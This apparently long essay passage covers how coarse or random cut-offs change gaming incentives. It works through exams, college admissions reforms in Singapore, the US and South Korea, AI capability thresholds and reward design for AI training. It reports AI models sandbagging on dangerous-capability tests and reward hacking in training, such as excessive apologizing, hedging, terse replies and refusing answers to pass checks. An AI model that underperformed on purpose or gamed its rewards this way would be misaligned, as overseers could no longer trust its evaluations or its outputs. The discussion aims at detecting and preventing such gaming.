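The booklet of exam tricks costs $50 and adds four marks. Suppose that passing earns a prize of $100. With a fixed pass mark of 60, a candidate who would otherwise score 57 buys the booklet, passes with 61 and comes out $50 ahead. Now suppose the examiner will instead draw the pass mark at random, after the exam, from the 20 whole numbers between 51 and 70. Four more marks then raise the same candidate's chance of passing from 35% to 55%. That increase is worth only $20, so neither this candidate nor anyone else buys the booklet.

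If the prize is $1,000, the random pass mark makes things worse. With a fixed mark of 60, only candidates heading for 56 to 59 buy the booklet. With a random mark, four extra marks are worth up to $200, and everyone heading for 48 to 68 buys the booklet. If equal numbers of candidates are heading for each mark, more than five times as many buy it as with the fixed mark.

The difference comes from how thinly the examiner spreads the reward. A pass mark drawn from w equally likely values is worth v/w a mark to candidates within the range, where v is the prize. If a trick costs k and adds g marks, the random pass mark deters everybody when

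w > gv/k.

A range of more than eight marks is enough for the $100 prize, but for the $1,000 prize the range would have to exceed 80 marks, which is most of the scale.

For a candidate who doesn't mind risk, a random cut-off gives the same incentive as a reward for every mark in the range. Making a cut-off uncertain therefore undoes the effect of coarse grading on incentives. This helps when a trick is worthwhile for a large reward at a single cut-off but not for a small reward per mark. It also makes the result less accurate. In this example, a candidate with 52 passes 10% of the time and one with 68 fails 10%.

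### Fairness and appeals

The most common objection to random rules is that they treat equal candidates unequally. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical features. Geary and Gouk reply that fixed rules are also unfair, because an evaluator that sets a strict one to keep out gamers will also reject some qualified people, often those least able to game.

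An examiner can meet much of the objection by drawing one pass mark at random for everyone who sits the exam on the same date. Two candidates who score 62 then get the same result, and the incentive stays the same because the pass mark is just as uncertain beforehand. The unfairness is now between people who sit the exam on different dates. Someone may fail with 62 in June after a friend passed with 55 in January. That might be acceptable for a prize, but probably not for a medical license.

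Random rules also make appeals harder. A candidate who fails because of an unlucky draw can't point to a mistake, and favoritism is hard to prove. The evaluator should publish the odds in advance and use a draw that outsiders can verify. Candidates can then challenge their mark or how the evaluator ran the draw, but not its result.

Secret rules are worse in this respect, because candidates can't show that the evaluator misapplied a rule they haven't seen. To address this, the evaluator can give a sealed copy of the rule to a third party before the exam and publish the rule afterward. The evaluator then needs a new rule for the next exam.

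Applicants can defeat a random rule by applying repeatedly. If an unqualified applicant has a 30% chance of acceptance each time and can apply three times, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The evaluator should keep an applicant's first draw until something relevant changes.

### Capability thresholds for AI models

Some cut-offs give people a reason to want a low score. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold in a dangerous field such as hacking or biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has levels called High and Critical. Safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so a developer may gain if its model scores just below a threshold. Developers usually write the thresholds, run many of the tests and interpret the results themselves,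 so they have even more control over the outcome than the teachers who graded their own schools' Regents exams.

Lowering a score is also much easier than raising one. A developer can give the model fewer attempts, weaker tools or poorly chosen instructions, whether by design or through haste or wishful thinking. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Because all this takes so little effort, Perez-Richet and Skreta's conclusion about free cheating applies, and the evaluator has to rely on detection. Outside testers can try to get the best performance they can from the same model and compare its results with its scores on ordinary programming benchmarks, where the developer wants it to do well. A model that leads on those benchmarks but fails basic hacking tasks needs a closer look.

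A safety margin can help if developers can lower a score only so far without attracting attention. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a developer could hide at most 15 points. A threshold of 35% would then catch every dangerous model. As in the emissions example, the drawback is that this puts honest developers at a disadvantage. A developer that reports a true score of 40% has to add safeguards that its model doesn't need, while a less scrupulous one with the same model reports 30% and avoids them.

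The Regents reforms also suggest that people outside the company should score the tests, and that the rules should forbid repeating a test because of which side of the threshold the result fell on. Suppose a model completes 52% of tasks on average, and the threshold is 50% on a test of 200 tasks. The model has about a 26% chance of scoring below the threshold by luck. If the developer can repeat the test until the model scores below the threshold, up to a total of three independent tests, that chance rises to about 60%. The developer should fix the number of tests in advance and count them all.

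A random threshold would be a poor choice here. The reward for staying below the line is large and lowering a score takes little effort, so gv/k is too large for any realistic range of thresholds to deter a developer. A random line would also let some dangerous models through by chance. Making the tasks uncertain is more promising. If outside testers choose them from a large pool after the developer has handed over the model, the developer can't prepare it to fail those specific tasks. But this wouldn't expose a model trained to do badly at hacking in general, so testers would also have to check whether a little further training restores the ability.

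## Coarser examination scores in theory and practice

College applicants compete for a fixed number of places. If every applicant gains ten points at a cram school, their order stays the same and so does the place each one gets. An examiner can reduce this wasted effort by reporting scores in broad bands and letting the students in each band draw lots for places. However, some able students then end up at worse colleges than they would have with exact scores. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, work out when the reduction in preparation makes up for this, even for the most able students.

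### When pooling ranks helps everyone

In their model, each college seat has a value between 0 and 1, and all students agree on these values. A seat of value y is worth xy to a student of ability x, who also has to put effort into preparing for the exam. Under exact ranking, the student with the highest score gets the best seat, the student with the second-highest score gets the second-best seat, and so on.

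Suppose seat values are evenly spread, so a student who outranks a share q of the others gets a seat of value q. To find out how much of that value is left after preparation, take two students of almost equal ability. The abler one could prepare exactly as much as the other and get almost the same seat, but would value it slightly more. In a large competition, that small extra value is the only advantage the abler student keeps. Adding up these advantages from the bottom of the ability scale gives a student's net benefit:

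U(x) = ∫₀ˣ y(t) dt,

where y(t) is the value of the seat that a student of ability t gets.

If the examiner instead pools everybody in a full lottery, nobody has a reason to prepare. Each student gets a seat of value 0.5 on average, which is worth x/2.

Whether exact ranking or the lottery is better depends on how ability is distributed. If the share of students with ability below x is x², a student of ability x gets x³/3 under exact ranking and x/2 under the lottery, which is more at every ability, so the lottery benefits everyone. If the share is √x, exact ranking gives the student (2/3)x^(3/2), which is less than x/2 only when √x is below 3/4. Since √x is the share of students with lower ability, the lowest three quarters gain from the lottery and the top quarter loses.

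| Share of students outranked | Net benefit if share is x²: exact ranks | Lottery | Net benefit if share is √x: exact ranks | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With x², able students are common, and half of all students have an ability above 0.71. The top student therefore has many close rivals and uses up two thirds of the best seat's value staying ahead of them. With √x, half have an ability below 0.25, so the top student has few close rivals and uses up only a third of the value.

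The same logic applies to narrower bands. Suppose the examiner pools only the lower half of the ranking. With x², the student at the top of the band gains 0.06. Everyone above the band gains the same amount, because the band is now more attractive to the students in it and staying ahead of them takes less preparation. With √x, the student at the top of the band loses 0.02 and has more reason to try to get out of it, so everyone above has to prepare more and also loses 0.02.

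Krishna and colleagues prove that pooling a single band harms nobody if the ablest student in it doesn't lose. For a band that covers abilities from a to b, the condition is

(1 / (F(b) − F(a))) · ∫ₐᵇ y(x) dF(x) ≥ (1 / (b − a)) · ∫ₐᵇ y(x) dx,

where F(x) is the share of students with ability below x. The left side is the average seat in the band, counting every student equally. The right side counts every level of ability equally, however few students have it. For a full lottery, the left side is 1/2 in both examples, while the right side is 1/3 with x² and 2/3 with √x.

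If an examiner does not know how much students value each college, a stricter condition is enough. For every ability level in the band, the share of the band's students below that level must be no larger than it would be if abilities were spread evenly across the band.

### An estimate for Turkey

Krishna and colleagues applied the model to data on Turkish students, who can retake the university entrance exam every year. They inferred the value of a higher rank from students' decisions to retake the exam, and the cost of a higher score from their choices among public, private and selective high schools, with or without preparatory courses.

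In the estimated distribution, the lowest half of applicants resembles the x² example, with ability concentrated toward the top of the group's range. Higher up, ability thins out as in the √x example. Pooling therefore works at the bottom of the ranking but not at the top. Pooling about the lowest 52% of scores would help those students and harm nobody, whatever value students placed on each college. Under the estimated values, the pooled band can cover about 63% of scores before anyone above it loses. Pooling that many raises average utility by about 32%. Students in the band gain 83% on average, and the others' utility doesn't change.

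In the model, students in the band stop preparing because every score in it leads to the same lottery. Students near the top of the band can expect a worse college than under exact scores, but avoiding the effort of preparation more than makes up for this. These gains are averages over the lottery, so a student who draws a bad place may still wish the exam had reported exact scores.

No country has tried this policy, and the model assumes that students choose their scores exactly. Krishna and colleagues relaxed that assumption by simulating the same band with random variation in scores and the option to retake. The band still benefited students at every starting level.

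They also ran a laboratory experiment with 602 people, who bought virtual study materials to reach the admission thresholds of imaginary colleges. Pooling raised total payoffs by 18.9%, close to the predicted 20%. Low-ability participants gained over 70%, slightly more than predicted. High-ability participants lost 1.7%, although the theory predicted no change. The loss came from people just above the band, some of whom stopped investing and took the lottery. These participants could have made the same choice as they did without pooling and received the same payoff, so they may have liked the lottery.

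The experiment tested whether people respond sensibly to a band when they know the thresholds. It didn't test the competition, because the researchers fixed the thresholds in advance instead of letting the participants' choices determine them.

### When preparation teaches something

The case for pooling depends on preparation teaching little of value. That is plausible for drilling past papers and learning test-taking tricks, but less so for all the investment counted in the Turkish estimate, which includes attending a selective or private high school. The model allows for benefits that students take into account, because it measures costs net of those benefits. But if better-taught students also become better doctors or engineers, other people lose when 63% of applicants stop preparing. A teacher who wants rank-seeking students to work harder, like the one in Dubey and Geanakoplos's analysis,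 would also see the drop in preparation as a loss.

The model also has only one exam and breaks ties by lottery. If colleges broke ties by interview instead, students would prepare for the interview. If the interview ranked students as accurately as the exam and took as much preparation, the top student's net benefit in the x² example would fall from 0.50 back to 0.33, and everyone else's would also return to its level under exact ranking.

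A fall in preparation for one exam is therefore weak evidence that gaming has fallen. An evaluator has to measure the total preparation for everything that helps decide who gets a place, and how much of that preparation teaches students something. Singapore, the United States and South Korea have all made important exam scores coarser, but none has published figures on both.

### Singapore's primary school exam

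Children in Singapore take the Primary School Leaving Examination (PSLE) at about the age of 12, and the result largely determines which secondary schools they can enter. In 2021 the government replaced the T-score, which measured how a child had done relative to other children, with a score based on fixed standards. Each child now gets a level from 1 (the best) to 8 in each of four subjects, and the levels are added to give a score from 4 to 32. The Ministry of Education explains in *Why is MOE changing the PSLE scoring system?* that this cut the number of possible scores from over 200 to 29, and that it wanted to stop separating young children by fine differences in results.

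With fewer possible scores, more schools share the same cut-off, so families have more schools to choose from at each score. More children also tie for the last places at popular schools. Little Day Out's *PSLE AL Scoring System*, a parents' guide, explains that schools break these ties by citizenship, then by how high the child ranked the school, and finally by ballot. Singapore's Ministry of Education estimated from simulations that about nine in ten children would avoid a ballot. The system therefore uses the kind of lottery that Krishna and colleagues recommend, but only for a small share of children.

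The reform also made some single marks more valuable. Marks from 85 to 89 all earn level 2 and 90 earns level 1, so a child heading for 89 in mathematics has a strong reason to chase one more mark, while a child heading for 87 has little. Parents who can't predict the exact mark may pay for extra lessons to be safe.

Changes in cut-offs add to the uncertainty. Chong, who has worked in private education for over a decade, argued in a letter to *The Straits Times* that the reform had made parents more anxious. Several parents had reported that cut-offs tightened by at least one point in 2024, and Chong advised aiming one point better than the published cut-off. One point is a large step on a scale with 29 values. A child with level 2 in all four subjects scores 8, and needs level 1 in one of them to reach 7.

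Spending on private tuition shows no obvious effect of the reform. The Star's *Singapore families spent S$1.8 billion on private tuition for children in 2023* (2025) gives totals of S$1.1 billion in 2013, S$1.4 billion in 2018 and S$1.8 billion in 2023. Spending rose by about 27% in the five years to 2018, before the reform, and by about 29% in the next five. Overall prices rose much faster in the second period, so real spending probably grew more slowly. Tan's *Households in S'pore spent S$1.4 billion on private tuition in 2018* (2019) gives average household spending as S$88.40 a month. By 2023 that average had risen by 19%, to S$104.80.

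We can't tell from these figures whether the reform worked. They cover children of all ages, most of whom weren't about to take the PSLE, and only one survey was done after the change. The pandemic and the end of mid-year exams may also have affected spending. In a parliamentary reply, Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) said it doesn't track what share of children in the last four years of primary school have tuition in each subject.

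Officials accept that pressure remains high. AsiaOne's *MOE to engage Singaporeans on PSLE, DSA and school choice* (2026) describes a review that began in April 2026 and will continue into 2027. A survey of 1,500 parents of primary school children that summer found more of them were anxious about their children falling behind. David Neo, a minister for education, said families were spending more time and money on tuition and enrichment. Members of the public have suggested changing the bands again, postponing the PSLE, making it optional or removing it.

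Some of the competition takes place outside the exam. Direct School Admission lets secondary schools offer places for talents such as sport or music. Neo said that for some families it had become "a second front" in an arms race, with children building a portfolio while they prepare for the PSLE. Gaming could have moved there when exam scores became coarser, but the scheme is older than the new scores, and families might have put more into it anyway. In *Education Arms Race*, a speech to parliament, Phua (2026) argues that families will keep spending on the exam itself as long as they believe it affects later opportunities.

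To find the effect of the reform, the government could compare children approaching the PSLE with older students whose exam kept its old scoring. Suppose average monthly spending on tuition rose from S$200 to S$230 for the younger group and from S$250 to S$300 for the older one. The estimated effect would be

(230 − 200) − (300 − 250) = −S$20,

so the reform would have reduced spending by S$20 a month from what it would otherwise have been, even though spending rose. If spending on portfolios for Direct School Admission rose by S$15 a month because of the reform, three quarters of the saving would have moved there. This comparison assumes that spending in the two groups would have risen by the same amount without the reform, which researchers could check using several earlier years.

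Even a real fall in tuition wouldn't prove there was less gaming, because some tuition teaches children the subject. The government could also give a sample of children a low-stakes test with unfamiliar questions. If tuition fell but results on that test didn't, the lost tuition probably taught mostly exam tricks.

### Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam

Doctors who want to practice in the United States usually take a licensing exam in three parts, or steps. Step 1 covers basic medical science, and most US medical students take it in their second year. Until January 2022, students received a three-digit score, which residency programs used when comparing applicants for specialist training. Students now receive only a pass or a fail.

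USMLE's *Performance Data*, from the program that runs the exam, gives pass rates for people taking Step 1 for the first time:

| Year | US schools granting MD degrees | US schools of osteopathic medicine | Schools in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| 2021 | 96% | 94% | 82% |
| 2022 | 93% | 89% | 74% |
| 2023 | 92% | 87% | 72% |
| 2024 | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| 2025 | 93% | 89% | 75% |

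(The figures count Canadian schools with US ones until 2024 and with other countries' schools in 2025.)

One would expect the pass rate to fall in 2022 if students prepared less. When exact scores counted, students who were confident of passing still had a reason to study for a higher score. Under pass/fail scoring, they can stop studying earlier, and a few who do will overestimate how much they know and fail.

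Other changes could explain much of the fall. USMLE raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 on the day it stopped reporting scores. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 4% of MD students scored below 194, as in 2021, about 5% would score below 196. The higher pass mark would then account for one of the three percentage points by which the MD pass rate fell in 2022. The rate had already fallen by two points the year before, when USMLE still reported exact scores. Another fall of that size would explain the rest, although a single year is weak evidence of a trend and the pandemic had disrupted testing in 2020.

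The mix of candidates changed too. The number of first-time candidates from schools in other countries rose by 30% in 2022, to about 22,000. Among all candidates, including people retaking the exam, the pass rate fell from 88% to 82%. If each group had kept its 2021 pass rate, the change in the mix alone would have lowered the overall rate to about 87%. USMLE also warns that many students changed the timing of their exam around the transition, so candidates in early 2022 may not have been typical. USMLE didn't change the exam's content or intended difficulty.

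Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, which students usually take after their main hospital placements, still reports an exact score. Most people take Step 3 only after their first year of residency, according to the American Medical Association's *Some specialties matched only residents who passed license exams on first try*. Step 2 is therefore the only part of the licensing exam that most residency programs can still use to rank applicants. iatroX's *USMLE Step 1 and Step 2 CK Pass Rates and Difficulty (2026)*, a page on a commercial website, concludes that the change moved the pressure to Step 2 instead of removing it. This is plausible, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement of how programs choose applicants or how long students study.

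Step 2 scores are consistent with a small shift in effort toward the exam. Michigan State University College of Human Medicine's *USMLE Board Scores* gives national averages of 247 in 2021–22, 248 in 2022–23 and 249 in 2023–24. Most US students who took Step 2 in 2021–22 had an exact Step 1 score, while most who took it in 2023–24 had only a pass. But the two-point rise is only about 0.13 standard deviations, and scores may have been rising anyway.

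Even if all the effort moved to Step 2, the change could be an improvement. Someone who will soon treat patients may benefit more from studying diagnosis and treatment than from memorizing biochemistry for a few extra points on Step 1. But students now get their only exact score later, when they have less time to change their plans if it is low. Programs may also give more weight to research, recommendations or the reputation of an applicant's medical school. Students can pursue all of these strategically, and those with good connections have an advantage.

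A clean comparison group is hard to find because Step 1 changed for everybody on the same day. Osteopathic students take their own licensing exam, but its first part stopped reporting scores a few months later. Comparing students who tested just before and just after the change wouldn't work either, since they could choose their exam dates.

Researchers could instead compare students aiming for highly competitive specialties, such as dermatology, with students aiming for less competitive ones. The first group had more to gain from a high Step 1 score. If its study time for Step 1 fell by 100 hours more than the other group's, and its study time for Step 2 rose by 80 hours more, most of the effort moved to Step 2. They would need records of students' plans from before the change, because the change may have affected which specialty students chose.

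USMLE could also examine the underlying Step 1 scores, which it needs to apply the pass mark. A fall in scores among students far above the pass mark would be better evidence of reduced preparation than a few more failures. To tell whether gaming has moved to Step 2, researchers could compare Step 2 scores with supervisors' later ratings of the same doctors. If doctors who score 250 now perform worse clinically than those who scored 250 before 2022, students have probably improved more at the exam than at medicine.

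### South Korea's year of grades only

Students who took South Korea's university entrance exam, the Suneung, in November 2007 received only a grade from 1 to 9 in each subject. The government wanted to reduce competition over small differences in scores and give school records more weight in admissions. After one year, it restored the more detailed scores alongside the grades.

The grades hid large differences and exaggerated small ones. The top 4% of candidates in a subject got grade 1, and the next 7% got grade 2. Someone who outscored 95% of candidates in every subject would therefore have had the same grades as someone who outscored 90%, but would have ranked far below someone who outscored 97% and got all grade 1s.

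*Rank Changes in Total Scores by Standard Score, Percentile Rank, and Stanine Score* tested the effect with records of students one university had admitted the year before. It recalculated their totals using three universities' admission formulas for each year. Many applicants whose totals had differed widely under the old formulas tied under the grade-only ones, and some moved up or down sharply within their department. In other departments, the order changed little. The loss of resolution therefore depended on how close the applicants' scores were and how the university combined their grades.

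Universities complained that they couldn't tell applicants apart. Unlike the colleges in Krishna and colleagues' model, they had alternatives to a lottery, including school records and their own essay exams. The 2008 admissions plan, which introduced the grades, had encouraged both. Critics warned that families would spend more on tutoring for the essays.

The best available evidence suggests the opposite. *Changes in the College Admissions System and Private Tutoring* (Lee Soo-jeong, 2010) compared final-year students in 2004 with those in 2007, who were applying under the new plan. The 2007 group spent much less on private tutoring and had fewer hours of it, after allowing for family background, students' and parents' ambitions, and differences between schools and regions.

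The finding gives reason to doubt that all the effort moved to other forms of tutoring. But it can't show that the grades caused the fall, because the plan also changed the role of school records, and other things may have changed between 2004 and 2007. Students may also have moved effort into their schoolwork without paying a tutor, which would still be displacement but might be useful if the schoolwork taught them more than exam practice did.

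The reversal provides a second test of whether the grades reduced tutoring. If they did, tutoring should have risen again in 2008 among final-year students, compared with younger students whose admissions were still several years away. If it stayed low, something else in the 2008 plan, or a wider trend, would be a better explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect because a new government was changing other admissions rules at the time.

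South Korea has since made parts of the system coarse again. The Suneung's English paper has reported only grades based on fixed standards since 2018, and anyone who scores at least 90 out of 100 gets the top one. This removed the direct competition for top grades, but the share of students who get one now depends on how hard the paper is, so the fixed standard can reassure students only if they can predict the difficulty. Lee Seung-ku (2025) reports in *English meltdown in South Korea's college scholastic ability test* that only 3.11% reached the top grade in 2025, compared with the roughly 7% that officials would consider appropriate, and that students turned back to cram schools.

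In 2025, the government reduced the number of high school grade bands from nine to five. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea Education Ministry announces plan to reduce choice* (2023) explains that the top band would grow from 4% to 10% of students, partly to limit demand for tutoring. Seoul's education office has proposed going further from the 2033 admissions cycle. According to Asia Business Daily's *December 10*, its plan would grade the Suneung in five bands based on fixed standards, make school records the main basis for admission, and add more essays and written answers to both. Students would gain less from single marks on the Suneung and have more reason to pay for help with essays and schoolwork.

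## Coarse rewards in the training of AI models

Developers use scores to train AI models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more common. For a mathematics problem, a simple program can check the answer and assign the reward. For tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a helpful reply, developers usually train a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. They then use its scores as the reward.

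To defend against gaming, developers can make a model's rewards coarser, but they can't hold back every score until training ends, because the model learns from those rewards.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Reward models make errors, and long training tends to exploit them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The model trained on those scores learned to keep apologizing, and the training run collapsed.

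Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early measurement of the problem. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its choices. When they optimized replies against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also when they simply generated n replies and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With the simpler method, the gold score followed

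R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far optimization has moved the replies from the model's original ones. For the best of n replies, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with the best of about 150 replies. With the best of 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried, it drops to 0.66.

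*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term over-optimization for the stage at which more proxy reward means less true reward. Ordinary random errors wouldn't cause this drop. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would still mean higher quality on average, though quality would rise by less than the score.

The drop can be severe. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, on the raw scores of a reward model. The reward rose throughout, but after one pass through the training data, an AI judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the starting model in only 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. In a later experiment with different data, one of four models, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed no such collapse.

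### How a pass mark changes what the model learns

Suppose a reply earns a reward of 1 if its score is at least 60 and 0 otherwise, and the score equals the reply's quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. A reply of quality q then passes with probability

Φ((q − 60)/5),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reward for a single attempt jumps at 60, but the average reward is a smooth curve.

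| Quality | Chance of passing | Increase from one more point of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003% | 0.004 percentage points |
| 50 | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| 60 | 50% | 7.9 |
| 65 | 84% | 4.4 |
| 70 | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| 75 | 99.9% | 0.07 |

A trick that adds three points to the score without improving the reply raises the chance of passing from 50% to 73% for a reply of quality 60, but by only about 0.1 percentage points for one of quality 75. At 75, the algorithm therefore gives almost no reinforcement to the trick or to a real improvement of the same size. At 40, replies pass so rarely that the model has little to learn from.

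### Groups that all pass or all fail

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's influence on training, called its advantage, is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, R_i equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group. With eight attempts of quality 60 in the example above, only 0.8% of groups are silent. At 70, 83% are.

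Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for this. If seven attempts pass and one fails, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each pass gets 0.38. Groups whose scores differ therefore have a strong effect, even when they are rare.

Developers can also avoid silent groups. A method called DAPO discards them and draws new ones. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 mathematics problems, then trained on the six closest to 50% and two others chosen at random. For the same amount of generated text, this raised accuracy on unseen problems by 1.7 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gain is modest, since ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the new method's accuracy when they doubled its initial learning rate.

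*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to pass/fail rewards because rewards that hardly vary slow learning. The noise makes the rewards vary within every group of attempts, but if all the attempts in a group passed or all failed, that variation is unrelated to which attempt was better.

Another solution is partial credit, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends when the score measures real progress, such as how much of an object in an image the model has located correctly. Pass/fail is enough when the model already succeeds sometimes. The same work describes a search agent that earned partial credit for words its answer shared with the correct one. During training, the agent made many unnecessary searches, and then training collapsed.

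### Capped and flattened rewards

A developer can keep a fine scale but make high scores worth less. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference as Reward (PAR). It compares the reward model's score for a reply, r, with its score for a reply from the starting model, r_ref:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

A trick that adds 1 to r raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73 if the two replies have equal scores, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if the new reply is already 4 ahead.

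The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with several versions of the reward and used an AI judge to compare each trained model with the starting model, adjusting for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score limited to one standard deviation either side of a running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a flattened score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
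| PAR | 70.8% |

The limit in the second row may have failed because it rises with the average score if training inflates that average. In a separate test, a fixed limit did reduce the gaming.

PAR did little to raise the best win rate a model reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. PAR made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps by stabilizing the critic, a reward-predicting network that some algorithms use but GRPO doesn't. GRPO's rescaling could be another reason, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches flattened differences out again. For example, eight scores between 0.991 and 0.998 can get the same advantages as eight scores between 1 and 8.

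### Giving similar replies the same reward

Answers with exactly equal scores remain tied after that rescaling. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. When asked to score answers to a question about who won at Wimbledon in 2019, a popular reward model called Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

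One method scores each reply several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups replies whose scores are probably close and uses each group's rank as the reward, so the cut-offs depend on the replies. On a test with several right answers per question, Skywork V1's raw scores put a good answer clearly above a bad one in 99.2% of pairs. Grouping reduced this to 97.4%, while splitting the replies at the median reduced it to 67.6%. A median split always fails about half the replies, even if nearly all of them are good.

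To test whether grouping reduces gaming, the researchers built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training comparisons favored replies that followed instructions correctly, but 10% in one mixture and 20% in another favored replies with hedging words such as "possibly" over equally correct replies in confident language. The researchers then used these reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the 20% mixture, training on the raw reward produced replies that were full of hedges and followed instructions less well. Grouping limited the hedging and preserved performance. Clipping extreme scores worked well with the 10% mixture but very badly with the 20% mixture.

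They also tried four existing reward models on three benchmarks, with two settings for the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. Grouping improved the average result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they found no significant difference in the other 14. But with only three runs per setting, even a large difference may not count as significant. In one of those 14, the average score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed. Even with grouping, training sometimes left the model worse than before. With a reward model called GRM and a weak KL penalty, the model scored 47.2% on MATH before this training, 45.9% after training on grouped rewards, and 39.5% after training on raw ones.

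*Echo-N1* (2025) likewise found that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones for training empathetic dialogue. They delayed gaming but did not prevent it.

### Pass/fail rewards for factual accuracy

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded a reply only if an AI checker found nothing in it that contradicted documents retrieved from the web. They compared this all-or-nothing reward with two graded ones: a general quality rating from 0 to 10, and VeriScore, which measures the share of claims that the documents support. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

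| Reward used in training | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Pass/fail | 37.5% | 53.9% |

VeriScore made the model more accurate but less helpful, because the model could earn credit with true but vague or irrelevant claims. With the pass/fail reward, the claims the model left out were mostly wrong. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

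Two further tests help separate the effects of coarseness and the checker. When the researchers made VeriScore a pass/fail reward with a cut-off at 0.5, training still made replies less helpful, so the cut-off didn't fix a poor measure. When they kept their own checker but had it rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. The second test is better evidence for coarse rewards because the checker was the same.

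### Tricks that pass the check

A pass/fail reward gives full credit for any trick that gets a pass, such as saying less. If each claim in a reply has an independent 90% chance of being true, a reply with ten claims has a 35% chance of containing no errors, while a reply with two has an 81% chance. Chen and colleagues found that their model produced very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was weak. A stronger penalty prevented this.

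The checker also accepted "I don't know" as an answer to short factual questions. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. The developers wanted it to admit uncertainty, but the rule would give full reward to a model that never answered.

Singh and colleagues saw a milder case in mathematics. Their standard checker looked for the final answer in a box, but accepted the last number in the solution if there was no box. During training, the model gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker ended this without reducing accuracy.

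### Recovering detail from many coarse scores

Repeated pass/fail results can make up for much of the information missing from a single result, but more so for a model near the pass mark than for one far above it. In the example with a pass mark of 60, someone who knows the size of the scoring error can estimate quality from the pass rate. With 1,000 attempts at a quality of 60, the estimate is typically off by 0.20 points, compared with 0.16 if the exact scores are reported. At a quality of 75, almost every attempt passes, and the typical error is 1.3 points.

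This works only because the same reply can get different scores. If it always got the same score, repeating the test would give the same pass or fail every time, and the developer would have to vary the reply instead.

Training algorithms can use small differences in the same way. If a trick raises the pass rate from 50% to 51%, a developer would need about 20,000 attempts with it and 20,000 without it to tell the improvement from luck. Large training runs produce many more attempts than that, so coarse rewards slow the discovery of small tricks near the cut-off but don't prevent it.

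Developers can also use repeated sampling to give credit for individual steps in a solution. Singh and colleagues cut each mathematics solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. They used the share of correct endings to judge how promising the solution was at each point, and rewarded the steps that improved its chances. After equal numbers of training updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this reward than with pass/fail alone. But the extra endings made up 91% of the generated text. For the same total amount of text, the model was 14.3 points less accurate with the detailed reward than with pass/fail, and for the same training time it was 7.8 points less accurate.

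### Choosing among finished models

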